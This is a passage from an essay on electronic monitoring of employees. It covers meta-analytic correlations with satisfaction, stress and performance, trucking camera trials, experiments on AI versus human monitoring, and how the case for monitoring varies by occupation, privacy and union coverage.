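
A second team reached much the same result from 70 samples. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reported these average correlations with monitoring, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---:|
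| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If half the workers in a company were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. But the finding on performance matters a lot, because earlier research, as Siegel describes it in his dissertation, found mostly harm to well-being but gains in performance, which would at least have given employers something in exchange for the stress.

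Risky driving fell in the trucking trials, but this does not necessarily contradict the meta-analyses, because the two bodies of research measured different things. The meta-analyses usually measured the quantity or quality of someone's work, while the trucking trials counted particular dangerous acts. In most of the trials, a supervisor also coached the drivers. Bell and colleagues could not show that lights in the cab worked without coaching, which is close to the psychologists' result. An average near zero can also hide gains in some jobs and losses in others. An earlier version of the first review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no gain in performance when the monitoring had no explicit purpose. Monitoring may still help when its purpose is clear, as it is with a drowsiness alarm.

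Most of the pooled studies predate AI that can judge behaviour by itself. In 2024 the Cornell researchers Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published four experiments, with about 1,200 participants, that compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by a person. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while a person, or what they believed was an AI, watched and told them to try harder. Those who thought an AI was watching criticised the monitoring more and produced fewer ideas. In the largest experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre. They felt they had less autonomy under AI and were more inclined to resist, but less so if the AI was meant to help them develop rather than evaluate them.

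In earlier experiments by Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast (2021), by contrast, people were more willing to accept tracking when only technology was involved, because they worried less about another person judging them. The results may differ because the software did different things. Software that gives people information about themselves lets them see it without another person watching. When software criticises them, it does a supervisor's job, but they can't argue with it.

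Truck and van drivers have complained about both the people who watch their clips and the software that lowers their scores. But the experiments were short and nobody's job depended on the result, so they are a better guide to first reactions than to how people feel after a year.

### What is unusual about trucking

The best reason for monitoring truck drivers who object is that their work can endanger other people. This applies almost equally to bus drivers and crane operators. Office work, like most jobs, doesn't pose this danger, so monitoring is harder to justify there. An office employer may have other good reasons for monitoring, such as preventing fraud, but those usually require a log of who opened which file rather than a camera pointed at anyone's face.

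Truckers also work alone, so without a device nobody may know that a driver is nodding off. In a kitchen or a hospital ward, colleagues can see when someone is exhausted, so the employer learns less from a camera, and monitoring is again harder to justify. On privacy, though, monitoring is easier to justify in most other workplaces, because truckers sleep and eat in their cabs, and filming a shop floor intrudes much less than filming what is in effect a bedroom. Monitoring is hardest to justify for people who work from home, because a webcam intrudes on a home, as a truck camera does, but usually without any danger to the public to excuse it.

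Trucking has outcomes that a company can count, such as crashes and hard stops. In teaching or nursing, software is more likely to count whatever is easy to record, such as time at a screen, and people can raise that number without doing the job any better. That makes monitoring harder to defend. But some workplaces have outcomes that are both meaningful and far more common than crashes, and there the employer can find out quickly whether monitoring works. Suppose a warehouse makes mistakes in 2% of its orders and wants to know if monitoring cuts them by a fifth:

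7.85 × (0.02 + 0.016) ÷ 0.004² = about 17,700 orders per group

Twenty packers who each handle 100 orders a day would pack that many orders in nine days. The warehouse should allow longer, because orders from the same packer are not independent, but it could still measure the effect of monitoring in a month or two. Trucking has not established the effect on crashes in more than 15 years. If an employer can run such a test and doesn't, its claim that the monitoring is necessary is weak.

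Turnover is high in trucking. A driver who hates the camera can often find another carrier, which makes consent a little more meaningful, and the constant supply of new drivers gives carriers more people to coach. An airline captain who changes employers usually starts again at the bottom of the seniority list. When leaving is that hard, monitoring is harder to justify by individual consent alone. Long careers do make it easier to negotiate, though, and few truckload drivers would stay with a carrier long enough to complete ten years of talks.

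Weak union coverage is the most common of these features. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most workplaces are more like a non-union trucking company than an airline. Monitoring is easier to justify where a union can bargain over it and check that the employer keeps its word, as the pilots' gatekeeper does. An employer without a union could let its workers elect a gatekeeper. But few people would want the job without a contract that protects them from dismissal, because they would sometimes have to refuse to give a manager a worker's name.
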